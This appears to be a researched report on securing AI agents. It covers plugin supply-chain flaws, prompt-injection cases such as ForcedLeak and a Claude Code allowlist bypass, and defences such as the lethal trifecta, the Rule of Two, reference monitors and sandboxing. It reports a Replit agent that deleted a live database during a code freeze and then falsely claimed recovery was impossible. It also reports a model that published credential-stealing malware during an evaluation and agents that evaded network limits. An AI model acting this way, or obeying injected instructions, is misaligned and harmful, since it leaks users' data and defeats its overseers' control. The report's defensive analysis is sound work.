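The attack on the first three agents used Git branches, which are movable labels for lines of development. A branch can have almost any name, including a commit's hash, and in this case Git resolved the hash to the branch instead of the commit. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could name a branch after the pinned hash, point it at hostile code and make it the default branch. The agent would install that code and still record the plugin as correctly pinned. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit but then looked it up through a temporary label, FETCH_HEAD, which an attacker could also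 use as a branch name.

The hash function itself worked as intended. Constantin explains in an article on the flaw that the fix is to read the identifier of the code Git actually delivered and stop if it differs from the pin.

Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), the flawed step ran again whenever a marketplace moved a pin to a newer version, so hostile code could replace a plugin installed long before without any action by the user. The attacker still had to control the plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking it over. The attack also required a branch name that looked like a full hash, which GitHub rejects but Bitbucket and self-hosted servers allow.

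AIR built working attacks against all four agents in May and told the vendors in June. The vendors responded differently.

| Agent | Response | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed its fix on 17 June | 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI added the missing check, which AIR verified on 12 August | 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub replied that its platform blocks the misleading branch names | None when AIR published |
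| Gemini CLI | Google said it was retiring the product and pointed users to a newer agent, Antigravity | None planned |

IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that AIR answered GitHub by saying Copilot also installs plugins from repositories hosted elsewhere. GitHub's reply therefore covers only some of the plugins Copilot accepts. Anthropic's release notes for the fixed version didn't mention the flaw, so users who read them to decide whether to update had no sign that the update mattered.

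AIR argues that no marketplace could fully fix this, because the agent looks up the pin on the user's machine. Accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub would block the branch trick but not the Gemini CLI version. A company that reviewed and pinned every plugin would still have been exposed until it updated the agent. In Anderson's terms, the installer was a trusted component, because its failure was enough to break the policy.

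AIR sells a marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected. It also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. That claim is hard to accept because OX Security had reported a flaw in widely shared MCP software five months earlier.

### Checking again after installation

A company can repeat the hash comparison after installation to detect files that have changed since someone approved them. It can do the same for an MCP server's tool descriptions. In the WhatsApp demonstration, this would have detected the fact-of-the-day tool's new description before the agent acted on it. But genuine updates also change hashes and descriptions, so someone has to decide which changes to accept. If that person approves every update automatically, the check offers little protection.

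Remote servers are harder to re-check because the company can't see their code. As Red Hat notes, a server's operator can change what the server returns without any commit or review on the customer's side. The server could keep the same description and address while its program began copying every record it handled. Most MCP servers in OX's survey were remote, so this limitation is common. The company then has to rely on the operator, or on permissions that limit what the server receives.

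### Who should secure a shared component?

A component can pass all these checks and still be unsafe in the way other developers use it. In April 2026, OX Security and Anthropic disagreed about who is responsible when this happens. They disputed how Anthropic's official software starts a local MCP server, which had let users of GPT Researcher run any command they entered.

OX called this a systemic flaw in a shared component. It had run commands on six official services of companies with paying customers. According to ITPro, its researchers also went through more than 30 disclosure processes, which led to ten public vulnerability records rated critical or high. They argued that tens of thousands of developers couldn't each be expected to find and fix the problem, since "Developers are not security engineers". On this view, the maintainer of shared software should protect the projects that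 build on it from predictable mistakes.

Anthropic called the behaviour expected and said changing the configuration requires the user's permission. LangChain, whose software connected GPT Researcher to Anthropic's, also called it expected. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with this kind of connection and to make developers responsible for securing code. Every developer who adopts the software therefore has to control who can supply the command.

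Anthropic's position has a technical basis, because the interface exists to start programs. The official software can't distinguish a command written by the machine's owner from one written by a stranger, whereas the application usually can. However, the maintainer can make the safe choice easier, for example by having the software refuse commands outside an approved list unless a developer turns the restriction off. That might break existing applications. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that the refusal to patch suggested the problem wasn't easy to fix without affecting functionality.

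Signatures and pins can't settle this dispute, because the official software was genuine and worked as its makers intended. Scanning the application would be more useful. The value-tracing check in Gandhi and colleagues' scanner looks for outside input that reaches a command, and the same technique could find this mistake in an application such as GPT Researcher. OX helped patch many of the affected projects individually, which shows that developers can fix the problem themselves, but also that Anthropic's approach requires a lot of repeated work.

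### Stopping a component before it runs

The best argument for verification is that a registry can block a hostile component for all its users before it runs. This protects even agents with broad permissions, and it matters most for components such as the support agent's database server, which tight permissions alone can't make safe. Users also don't have to configure anything, whereas each company has to set its own agents' permissions.

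A registry that misses a hostile component can still protect later users by removing it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had published a credential-stealing package on PyPI during a security evaluation that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to Trent, the package ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and the malware stole its credentials, so scanners that run suspicious code need to be isolated too. PyPI's defences removed the package after about an hour, which prevented further installs from there.

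## How do agents cause harm when every component is genuine?

Even if registries removed every hostile component, agents could still cause harm. An attacker can put hostile text into something a genuine agent is supposed to read, such as an email or a customer record. An agent can also make a damaging mistake with no attacker involved. In both cases, the signatures are valid and the installed files match the approved ones, because nobody has tampered with the agent's components.

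### ForcedLeak: from a web form to the customer database

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep customer records, and its Agentforce platform lets them build agents that work with those records. In September 2025, Noma Security publicised an attack on Agentforce that it named ForcedLeak. The attack began with Web-to-Lead, a feature that lets companies put a form on a public web page, for example to collect the details of people at a conference. Each completed form becomes a lead, a record of a potential customer.

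The Hacker News (2025) describes how the attack worked:

1. An attacker fills in the form and writes instructions for the agent in its Description field.
2. An employee later asks the agent to process the new lead, using an ordinary request.
3. The agent reads the record and follows both the employee's request and the attacker's hidden instructions.
4. Following those instructions, the agent searches the customer database for sensitive information about leads.
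5. The agent sends the information to an outside domain that Salesforce's software allows it to contact.

The last step worked because the allowed domain, which was related to Salesforce, had expired. Anyone could buy it for as little as $5 and receive whatever the agent sent there.

This is indirect prompt injection, as in the hostile email to the support agent, but here the agent read a stranger's instructions in an ordinary customer record from the company's own database. The attacker didn't need to contact the employee. Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce products, reports that Noma listed predictable employee queries among the weaknesses, since an attacker can guess how staff will ask about a new lead. Noma had first asked Agentforce a general-knowledge question. The agent answered, which suggested it would accept other requests outside its job.

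Vetting Agentforce's components would not have stopped this, because the platform, the form and the database were all genuine. Salesforce had also limited the agent's capability by restricting where it could send data, but this failed because one allowed domain no longer belonged to the owner Salesforce had in mind. Attackers who hijack abandoned skill repositories exploit the same weakness, since an approval stays attached to a name after the owner changes. Regular checks on who owned each allowed domain would have closed this route. Such checks are a component-trust measure, applied to the places an agent can send data.

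According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, the flaw's severity score rose from 9.1 to 9.4 out of 10. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* says the theft could have happened, so the case is a demonstrated attack path rather than a known loss. It also notes that Noma sells a security platform for AI agents. Salesforce has since patched the flaw.

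### A list of safe commands that was too broad

Claude Code can run commands on a developer's machine. In early 2025 it asked for approval before running most commands, except those Anthropic had listed as safe. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, a post on a security researcher's blog, reports that some of the listed commands could contact outside servers. Claude Code also read files in the current project without asking. An attacker could therefore hide instructions in a source file that led the agent to read a secret, such as an access key, and send it to an outside server without the developer's approval.

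The researcher reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic fixed it by 6 June. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and rates its severity 7.1 (high). The list approved commands by name, but a command's safety also depends on its input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly argues that the agent didn't need every shell command, with unrestricted inputs, at every moment.

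The model itself provided some protection, but not reliably. It refused the researcher's first, direct requests and refused to contact addresses commonly used in security testing, but it complied once the researcher disguised the purpose of the request and used an unfamiliar address.

The researcher found the list by reading Claude Code's program code, then gave it to Claude and asked which commands an attacker could abuse. Inspecting a component revealed the problem in this case, but the researcher had to examine what the agent could do without approval. Confirming that Anthropic had published the program would not have revealed the problem.

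Anthropic later fixed a similar mistake. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* records that the agent's web-fetching tool treated all of huggingface.co as pre-approved. Anyone can upload AI models to Hugging Face, so the approval also covered pages an attacker could control, which gave attackers another way to extract data.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 an agent deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, apparently with no attacker involved. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an app with the agent, which came from Replit, a platform where agents write software from users' descriptions. SaaStr later published an account of what the agent could do and what it did.

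The agent had direct access to the production database, which held live business data. Replit apps at the time used a single database for both development and live use, which SaaStr hadn't realised. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had repeatedly told the agent about it, including eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the model's input, and SaaStr says Replit's design offered no way to enforce it.

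During the freeze, the agent received empty results from some database queries and then ran destructive commands that deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". That explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can generate a plausible account of its behaviour without any record of why it chose an action.

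The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, quotes a post from 19 July in which Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. The Stack says Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". SaaStr says the agent's false statement nearly prevented the recovery. It calls the statement a lie, but the agent's lack of documentation would explain it without any intent to deceive.

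Most of the detail comes from Lemkin, including screenshots of what appear to be the agent's messages, and nobody has published a full log. But according to Fortune (2025), Masad confirmed that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database and wrote that this "should never be possible".

Replit responded by automatically separating the two databases. According to its current documentation, Replit connects the agent's sessions to the development database, while the published app uses the production one. A similar mistake in one of those sessions would destroy test data. Replit also improved its rollback system, gave the agent access to internal documentation and announced a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a code freeze.

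Nothing in the published accounts suggests a forged or altered component. Vetting the supplier might still have helped, because a customer who asked how Replit stored data could have learned that development and live use shared a database. As with Claude Code, the useful question would have been what the agent could access. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin drew the same lesson and warned users to be completely sure what data an agent can access.

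### Eleven attacks and five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses the Claude Code attack and ten others on working products. It calls the cases representative but doesn't explain how the researchers selected them. Ten of the eleven come from Embrace The Red, which is also one author's affiliation. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate their position that security must not depend on the model, so the counts can't measure how common each failure is among agents in general.

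The paper checks each attack against five principles. One protects the trusted computing base, the set of all components that are trusted in Anderson's sense. The violations marked in the summary table don't fully match those discussed in the case descriptions.

| Principle | What it requires | Cases in the summary table | Cases in the written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent gets only the permissions its task needs | 6 | 7 |
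| Tamper resistance of the trusted computing base | Attackers can't alter the parts that enforce the rules | 2 | 3 |
| Complete mediation | The system checks every request against the policy | 3 | 4 |
| Secure information flow | Sensitive information doesn't reach untrusted places | 11 | 11 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for mistakes by users, administrators and developers | 2 | 1 |

The summary table and the descriptions differ on three attacks. Unlike the table, the descriptions list a violation of least privilege in an attack on ChatGPT's memory, and violations of mediation and tamper resistance in an attack on the code editor Cursor. The table marks the human weak link for an attack on Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, but the description doesn't name it as a violation.

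Secure information flow scores eleven out of eleven partly because the paper applies the principle more broadly than it defines it. The definition concerns leaks of sensitive information. But when the paper discusses Devin, a coding agent that made its own files public after reading a hostile website, it also counts the agent's acceptance of instructions from an unknown source as a violation. By that standard, every successful prompt injection violates the principle, so a list of such attacks will always get a perfect score, whatever else went wrong in them.

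The other principles distinguish the cases better. The attack on ChatGPT's memory violated tamper resistance, because a hostile document or website could add instructions to the stored preferences that the app relied on in later conversations. ChatGPT then sent each new conversation to the attacker by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. In another attack, injected instructions made Amp, another coding agent, edit its own settings file. Amp could approve more commands for itself or connect itself to a server that the attacker controlled. In the second case, hostile content led an agent whose original parts were all genuine to install a hostile component.

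Some of the attacks also required the user to do something. A hostile ticket in Jira, a work-tracking system, could make Cursor leak cloud credentials only if the developer had turned off approval for the Jira connection or for the agent's actions in general. An attack on Microsoft Copilot hid a user's data in a link, and the attacker received the data only if the user clicked the link.

The paper argues that its principles could have prevented many of these attacks, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to apply them fully to agents. In the Copilot case, for example, no one can list every safe web address in advance. The analysis is therefore better evidence of what went wrong than of how well capability limits would work in practice.

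All eleven attacks involve an outside attacker, so the analysis doesn't cover mistakes like the one at Replit. But the paper says its requirements also apply to model errors, and it separately discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face without an outside attacker directing them.

### Do these cases make component trust less important?

ForcedLeak and the Replit deletion show that genuine components are not enough to make an agent safe. These cases can't support the stronger conclusion, which people sometimes draw, that component trust matters less than limits on capability.

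The cases show that an agent can cause harm even when every component is genuine and unaltered. How much component trust contributes depends on how much less likely harm is then than when some component is hostile. Cases in which every component was genuine provide no information about how likely harm is when a component is hostile.

The same reasoning applies to limits on capability. The postmark-mcp package, which copied users' emails, shows that least privilege isn't sufficient either, but nobody concludes from this that permissions don't matter.

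Successful verification also skews the incident record. If a registry blocks a hostile package before anyone installs it, the package causes no harm and there may be no incident to study. As registries get better at this, hostile content and honest mistakes will account for a larger share of recorded harm. A high share could therefore mean that component trust has failed to address the main danger, or that it has already prevented much of the harm from hostile components.

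### Content as a supply chain

Supporters of component trust can also reply that the eleven attacks did involve unverified parts. Text that changes what an agent does works much like code, so a web page, a ticket or a customer record belongs to the agent's supply chain along with its packages. On this view, the mistake in ForcedLeak was to verify the software but not the text, and the remedy is to record the source of each piece of content.

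Software projects already blur the line between content and components. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes flaws that the security company Check Point found in how Claude Code handled a project's configuration files. If a developer copied and opened an untrusted project, settings in those files could run commands and steal the developer's Anthropic access keys. The developer saw the project as material to work on, but its files also controlled the agent's software. Checking the project's origin before opening it would have been ordinary supply-chain practice.

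*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts part of this argument. It compares an agent that picks up new instructions while working to a browser that loads new scripts while displaying a page. A browser can usually identify the address a script came from and restrict what it does, but an agent often can't identify the source of an instruction and has no equally dependable way to restrict its effects. The paper suggests that authenticating where content comes from could help. For example, a policy might let the agent rely more on technical documentation signed by its publisher than on an anonymous web page.

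The paper adds that authenticated text isn't necessarily safe or correct. The same is true of signed software, but the limit matters more for text because many agents exist to read what strangers write. If Salesforce had accurately labelled the Description field as written by an anonymous visitor, the company would still have wanted the agent to read it. The label would have prevented the leak only if a rule outside the model had stopped a visitor's text from triggering a search of other customers' records. That rule limits capability, but the system couldn't apply it without knowing who wrote the text.

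Origin records are also less useful when the content contains no instructions. According to the paper, hostile data can corrupt a tool's inputs even if the agent never obeys anything it reads. For example, a customer might email a support agent claiming to have paid more than the real price, and the agent might refund the larger amount. Knowing that the customer wrote the email wouldn't show that the figure was false, so the system has to check the figure against the order.

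In the Replit case, the agent deleted the database even though an authorized user had told it to leave the software alone. Better records of origin would not have prevented the deletion.

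## Which combinations of capability, autonomy and permission are dangerous?

Many abilities are harmless on their own. An agent that only reads strangers' emails can't leak a customer's order, because it has no access to orders. An agent that looks up orders but never reads outside text gives strangers no way to instruct it. The support agent reads strangers' emails, looks up orders and sends mail, so one hostile email could make it leak customer records. Three published rules are meant to identify dangerous combinations like this one.

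### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) is a blog post by the developer who coined the term "prompt injection". It names three properties that together let an attacker steal data, and the support agent has all of them:

- **Access to private data.** The agent can query the customer database.
- **Exposure to untrusted content.** This means any text or image that an attacker could get in front of the model, such as an incoming email.
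- **A way to send data out.** The agent replies to customers by email.

The hidden request for the last hundred customer records relies on all three properties, so the theft fails if any one is missing.

An agent can leak data in ways that are easy to overlook. According to Willison, a tool can send data out by contacting another service, loading an image or giving the user a link to click. Removing the support agent's mail tool would therefore not be enough to prevent leaks if the agent's software still loaded images from any address.

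Willison lists 14 products affected by such attacks between April 2023 and February 2025, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by blocking the way data could be sent out. Those fixes don't protect users who connect tools from different suppliers, because the users create the dangerous combination themselves. Sometimes a single component provides the whole combination. GitHub's official MCP server could read both private code and public issues, which an attacker can write, and could expose the private code in pull requests (proposed code changes).

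Willison distrusts products that claim to filter out hostile instructions. He says catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security, and attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. He advises people who combine tools to avoid the trifecta entirely.

The trifecta covers only data theft. If the support agent could edit the customer database, a hostile email might make it delete every record, even if the agent had no way to send data out.

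### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers destructive actions as well as leaks. Under this rule, an unsupervised agent may have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **[A]** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **[B]** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **[C]** It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as a file, a booking or a database record. A new session starts without the earlier text in the model's input. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires human approval of the agent's actions or another reliable check. Meta says the rule is necessary until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

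Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot, which reads its user's inbox and sends replies. The same changes would affect the support agent more severely.

| Property removed | Meta's change to Email-Bot | Effect on the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| [A] | Read mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | It ignores most customers, who are strangers |
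| [B] | Work without sensitive data or systems | It can explain the refund policy but can't look up an order |
| [C] | Send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | Staff have to check every reply |

Allowing mail only to trusted recipients wouldn't work for the support agent, because the person it replies to may be the attacker. The attacker could email the agent and ask for other customers' records in the reply.

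The company could instead limit each lookup to the orders of the customer who wrote in. If software outside the model confirmed the customer's identity, a hidden instruction could at most make the agent send customers their own orders. The agent would still have all three properties, because those orders are private data. Under the Rule of Two, it would be in the same category as an agent with access to the whole database.

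Applying the rule also requires judgement about what counts as sensitive. For example, an attacker could use a support agent to send phishing emails from the company's address, even if the agent has no database access and so seems to lack [B]. To prevent this, the company would have to treat its mail account as a sensitive system and therefore count the agent as having [B].

Removing [A] depends on knowing who wrote the agent's input. Meta gives the example of a coding agent that can change some of a company's production systems with little human supervision. Meta would filter everything the agent reads by author and have people review cases where the filter blocks legitimate data. This applies the central idea of component trust to content. The agent's safety therefore depends on the filter judging authors correctly.

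### No Excessive CAP

Noma Security, the company that publicised ForcedLeak, proposed a third rule in its 2026 report *Lethal by Design*, based on capabilities, autonomy and permissions (CAP). Noma uses "capabilities" only for an agent's tools and skills, which is narrower than "agent capability".

According to Help Net Security, the reasoning behind the rule is that a company can't guarantee that every MCP server and skill is free of hostile instructions, but it can limit what an agent does after reading them. Noma based the rule on an entry in a list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. OWASP also promotes least agency, the principle that an agent should have only as much freedom to act as its task needs.

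For capabilities, Noma recommends approving each tool individually and choosing narrow tools over broad ones. The support agent could have a tool that returns one customer's orders instead of one that runs any database query. Noma also recommends pinning MCP servers and reading a skill's instructions before installing it. Both are component-trust measures, so even a framework designed to limit damage depends partly on vetting.

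For autonomy, Noma recommends that a person approve actions that are hard to reverse. An agent that can run arbitrary code should need approval for almost everything outside a narrow routine, while a read-only agent can have more freedom. The support agent might send delivery updates by itself but wait for approval before promising a refund.

The main question about permissions is whose identity the agent uses. Many agents run under a shared account with broad access, so a successful attacker can reach everything that account can. Noma recommends credentials that belong to the agent's user, cover only the task and expire. This suits an employee's assistant, which can work with that employee's permissions. The support agent serves people who have no account on the company's systems, so the nearest equivalent is a temporary credential limited to one customer's records.

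Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026) explains that the three dimensions multiply. As a formula, this would be:

risk = capabilities × autonomy × permissions

If one factor is close to zero, the total stays low even when the others are high. For example, an agent with powerful tools is manageable if a person reviews every action before it happens. But the formula is only an analogy, because neither published account gives units for the factors or a threshold at which they become excessive.

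The analogy also fails in some cases. Human review reduces the risk only if the reviewer notices the problem. A read-only agent can still leak data if it can put private information in a web address and request that address. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* argues for grading access and autonomy separately. It says a read-only agent acting independently poses a fundamentally different risk from an agent that needs approval for each change. Multiplying the factors could give both agents the same score.

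### Noma's survey of MCP servers and skills

Noma also surveyed the components that organisations connect to their agents. According to Security Boulevard, it checked "hundreds" of popular MCP servers and skills for eight categories of risky capability.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| MCP servers in organisations that have high-risk capabilities | 76% |
| Popular skills with at least one risky characteristic | 62% |
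| Popular MCP servers that allow arbitrary code execution | One in four |
| MCP servers that can change state or data | 60% |
| Skills that can change state or data | 57% |

Help Net Security adds that half of the MCP servers able to communicate externally also handle untrusted input and have access to sensitive data. Each of these servers therefore has all three parts of the trifecta, as GitHub's MCP server did.

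These figures show what components can do, not how many are malicious or faulty. For example, a calendar tool that adds a meeting changes data, and people install it for that purpose. The 76% and 62% aren't directly comparable, because one counts high-risk capabilities in servers that organisations use and the other counts any risky characteristic in popular skills.

Security Boulevard concludes from Noma's figures on changing data that most enterprise agents can cause irreversible damage, but the figures don't show this, because Noma counted components rather than agents and many changes can be undone. Most agents may well be able to change data, though. If an agent used three MCP servers, each with an independent 60% chance of having this ability, the chance that at least one had it would be 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. This is only a rough guide, because real choices of servers aren't independent.

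Noma has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a platform that "governs what agents are allowed to do". Help Net Security's *Noma brings visibility and access governance to AI agents and MCP servers* describes one of Noma's products, which replaces shared credentials with a separate identity for each agent. This is close to what Noma's framework recommends for permissions.

### Noma's criticism of the Rule of Two

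Noma argues that the Rule of Two counts an agent's properties when it should measure how much damage the agent could do, which security engineers call its blast radius. Security Boulevard supports this argument with two incidents from July 2025.

In the attack on Amazon's Q coding extension, an outsider used a GitHub pull request to add an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Security Boulevard says the attack needed only two of Meta's three properties because it sent no data out. However, Meta's property [C] also includes changing state, and deleting files changes state. The agent also had access to sensitive systems, which is property [B].

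It is less clear whether the agent had [A], because the hostile instruction arrived inside the extension. If that instruction counts as untrustworthy input, the agent had all three properties and the rule would have required supervision. If the developer considered the extension trustworthy, the mistake was in vetting it. Neither reading supports the claim that the attack needed only two properties. This criticism would be stronger against the trifecta, which doesn't cover deletion.

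The other incident, the Replit deletion, is stronger evidence for Noma's view. The agent had [B] and [C], but the deletion didn't depend on hostile input. The Rule of Two lets an agent with only those two properties work unsupervised.

Meta says that following the Rule of Two doesn't sufficiently protect against agent mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, and that the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. The harm Replit's agent caused therefore shows a limit that Meta acknowledges, not a failure of the rule. But Meta's coding agent has the same two properties as Replit's, and Meta wants it to work with little human supervision. A company that applied only the Rule of Two could approve such an agent without asking what it could destroy by mistake.

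Noma also cites ForcedLeak, in which a stranger's hostile text sat inside trusted data. Security Boulevard says this undermines the Rule of Two's core assumption, but the text was still untrustworthy input because a stranger had written it. The agent had all three properties, so the rule would have required supervision. The case does show how easily a company could misclassify its own records as trustworthy.

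No Excessive CAP has the opposite weakness, because none of its three dimensions measures who can send text to the agent. An attacker could reach an agent that reads mail from the public much more easily than one that reads only internal reports, even if both had the same tools, autonomy and permissions. A company can sometimes prevent hostile text from reaching an agent, although Noma reasons that threats will keep arriving whatever the company does. The Rule of Two covers exposure to such text, while Noma's framework is better at distinguishing an agent that can expose one order from one that can expose the whole database.

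### When a useful agent needs every risky property

The main objection to all three rules is that many useful agents need the properties they restrict. The support agent has to read strangers' mail, look up private orders and reply. Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* calls the trifecta "nearly universal" among enterprise agents. Bowley argues in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how much the trifecta limits the uses of agents.

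Meta acknowledges that some highly sought-after uses won't fit the rule easily, such as background tasks where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Noma accepts that an agent may need risky properties and tries to narrow each one, but a support agent limited to one customer's orders can't investigate a problem that affects many customers.

### Splitting the work

Dividing a task into stages can keep the risky properties apart. Meta suggests one way to do this within a single session. An agent first searches the internet without access to private systems, then loses its ability to communicate externally and gains access to internal data. Hostile text from the internet may still be in the model's input, but the agent can no longer send out what it finds. The switch has to be one-way, because if external communication were restored, the agent could follow instructions in the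 hostile text and send out internal data.

The support agent could work similarly. After reading an email, it would lose access to outgoing mail, but it could still look up the order and leave a draft for a person to send.

The company could automate more of the process by using two agents. The first reads the email but can't access the database or send mail. It fills in a form with an eight-digit order number and one of eight types of complaint. The second agent never sees the email. It reads the form, looks up the order and sends a reply. If ordinary software rejects anything that doesn't fit the form, the hidden request for a hundred customer records can't reach the second agent.

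An attacker who controls the first agent can still choose what goes on the form. None of the 800 million (10⁸ × 8) possible combinations contains an instruction for the second agent to follow, but the form could contain another customer's order number. Ordinary software can limit the damage by sending the reply only to the address already stored with that order. Without this check, the second agent could become a confused deputy and give a stranger that customer's order details.

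The form also limits what the agents can do. A customer's problem may not fit any of the eight types, and the second agent can't read the email to find out more. Letting the first agent add a summary would give the second more detail, but the summary could include the attacker's request, perhaps reworded as something the customer wants. The second agent would then be processing untrustworthy input as well as reading private data and sending mail. This would recreate the original problem, even though each agent might seem to satisfy the Rule of Two when considered separately.

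Shared storage can have the same effect. In ForcedLeak, the public form couldn't read customer records, but it could save text that a more powerful agent read later. If the first support agent could write notes in a customer's file, an attacker could use those notes to reach the second. The company would therefore need to check every place where one agent writes and another reads, which becomes difficult in large systems. Digital IT News' *Noma Security Debuts Agentic Risk Map for AI Agent Security*, a report on another Noma product, says that agents call one another so often that organisations have lost track of where one compromise might lead.

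Splitting the work also doesn't protect against a hostile component in the more privileged agent. A hostile database server can copy records no matter how narrow the form is, and a hostile skill can give the second agent instructions that never appeared in an email. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that teams give unreviewed skills access to production databases because a skill "just formats a ticket", although they would never knowingly give an unreviewed software package the same access.

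## How can limits on an agent be enforced, and at what cost?

Limits on an agent only work if something enforces them while the agent runs. A written instruction can't enforce them because the model may not follow it, as happened in the Replit deletion. Most proposals therefore enforce limits with ordinary software placed between the model and everything it could affect.

### The reference monitor

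A reference monitor is a mechanism outside the model that checks every action the model requests against a policy. No action takes effect unless the monitor permits it. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, these actions include opening files, running commands, using the network and changing stored data. An authorised user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and text that the agent reads can't add permissions to it.

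The company with the support agent might write this policy:

- Look up orders only for the customer whose identity the software has confirmed.
- Send mail only to the address stored for that customer.
- Refuse everything else.

Suppose customer 882 writes to ask about a late parcel. Ordinary software confirms who the customer is and passes the email to the model. The request then goes through four steps:

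1. The model requests the orders of customer 882.
2. The monitor finds that 882 matches the confirmed customer and passes the request to the database server.
3. The model reads the order and requests a reply to the customer's stored address.
4. The monitor finds that the address matches and passes the reply to the mail tool.

Now suppose the email also contains the hidden line about the last hundred customer records, and the model follows it by requesting them. No rule permits this, so the monitor blocks the request before it reaches the database server. If the model then tries to send customer 882's orders to an outside address, the monitor blocks that too. The attacker has fooled the model but obtained no data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* doesn't count blocked requests like these as security violations.

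### What the company still has to trust

The monitor belongs to the trusted computing base, the parts of the system whose failure can break the policy. For the support agent, it also includes the operating system, the policy and the software that confirms the customer's identity. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* generally leaves tools outside the trusted computing base, but includes any part of a tool that helps enforce the policy. If the company relies on the database server to return only one customer's rows, the code that selects those rows has to be correct.

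The model may also attack the monitor by sending it malformed or deceptive requests. The monitor has to handle these safely, as an operating system does with requests from a hostile program. The paper recommends small, purpose-built monitors because they give an attacker less to exploit.

Even a perfect monitor cannot stop actions that bypass it. For example, if the refund skill's script can read the database password from a file, it can query the database directly, without making a tool request for the monitor to check. In the incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions through a shared package service, which made outside requests for them.

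If a monitor runs in the same process as the agent, code that takes control of that process may be able to interfere with the monitor's checks. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticises products built this way, citing Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which offers "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation".

### Sandboxing and network limits

The company can close the route through the refund script by running it in a sandbox. The script calculates an amount, so it needs neither the password file nor a network connection. The operating system can enforce these limits on the script and on any program the script starts. Zou and colleagues point out that a tool can start another program that does more than the tool's inputs suggest, so a monitor that inspects only tool calls can't enforce the same limits.

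Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. If the refund skill later needs current exchange rates, someone has to allow a connection to the service that provides them. People under time pressure may allow more access than the task needs.

Companies often limit connections by listing the domains an agent may contact. As ForcedLeak showed, such a list can become unsafe when a listed domain changes owners. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article by an OX Security researcher, describes the same weakness in public MCP servers. The 15,465 listed servers OX examined used 5,095 different hostnames. About 2.3% of the hostnames no longer worked, and six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A new owner would receive requests from every agent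 still set up to use the old server.

A company also can't tell much from a domain list about where its data goes. OX found that 15.6% of the hostnames led to infrastructure outside the United States. An operator can also move a server to another country after the company has approved it. Infosecurity Magazine reports OX's warning that the Model Context Protocol doesn't account for geographic region. A company could therefore keep its own cloud data in one country while its agents sent copies elsewhere. The company's sandbox can stop data from reaching a remote server but can't control what happens to the data once it's there.

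Sandboxes also can't evaluate the meaning of the data that passes through them. The operating system handles a hostile instruction in a tool's response as ordinary data, and it handles an email containing customer records much like a legitimate reply.

### Credentials that expire

A narrow credential limits what a permitted request can reach. The company could issue a temporary credential, called a token, for each email. One token might let its holder read only customer 882's orders for five minutes. If the monitor mistakenly permitted a query for a hundred customers' orders, the database would still reject it.

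Tokens like this also reduce what a hostile database server could steal. The server could no longer copy the whole table at once, although it could still save each customer's orders when that customer wrote in. Limiting credentials therefore reduces the company's need to trust the server's author but does not eliminate it.

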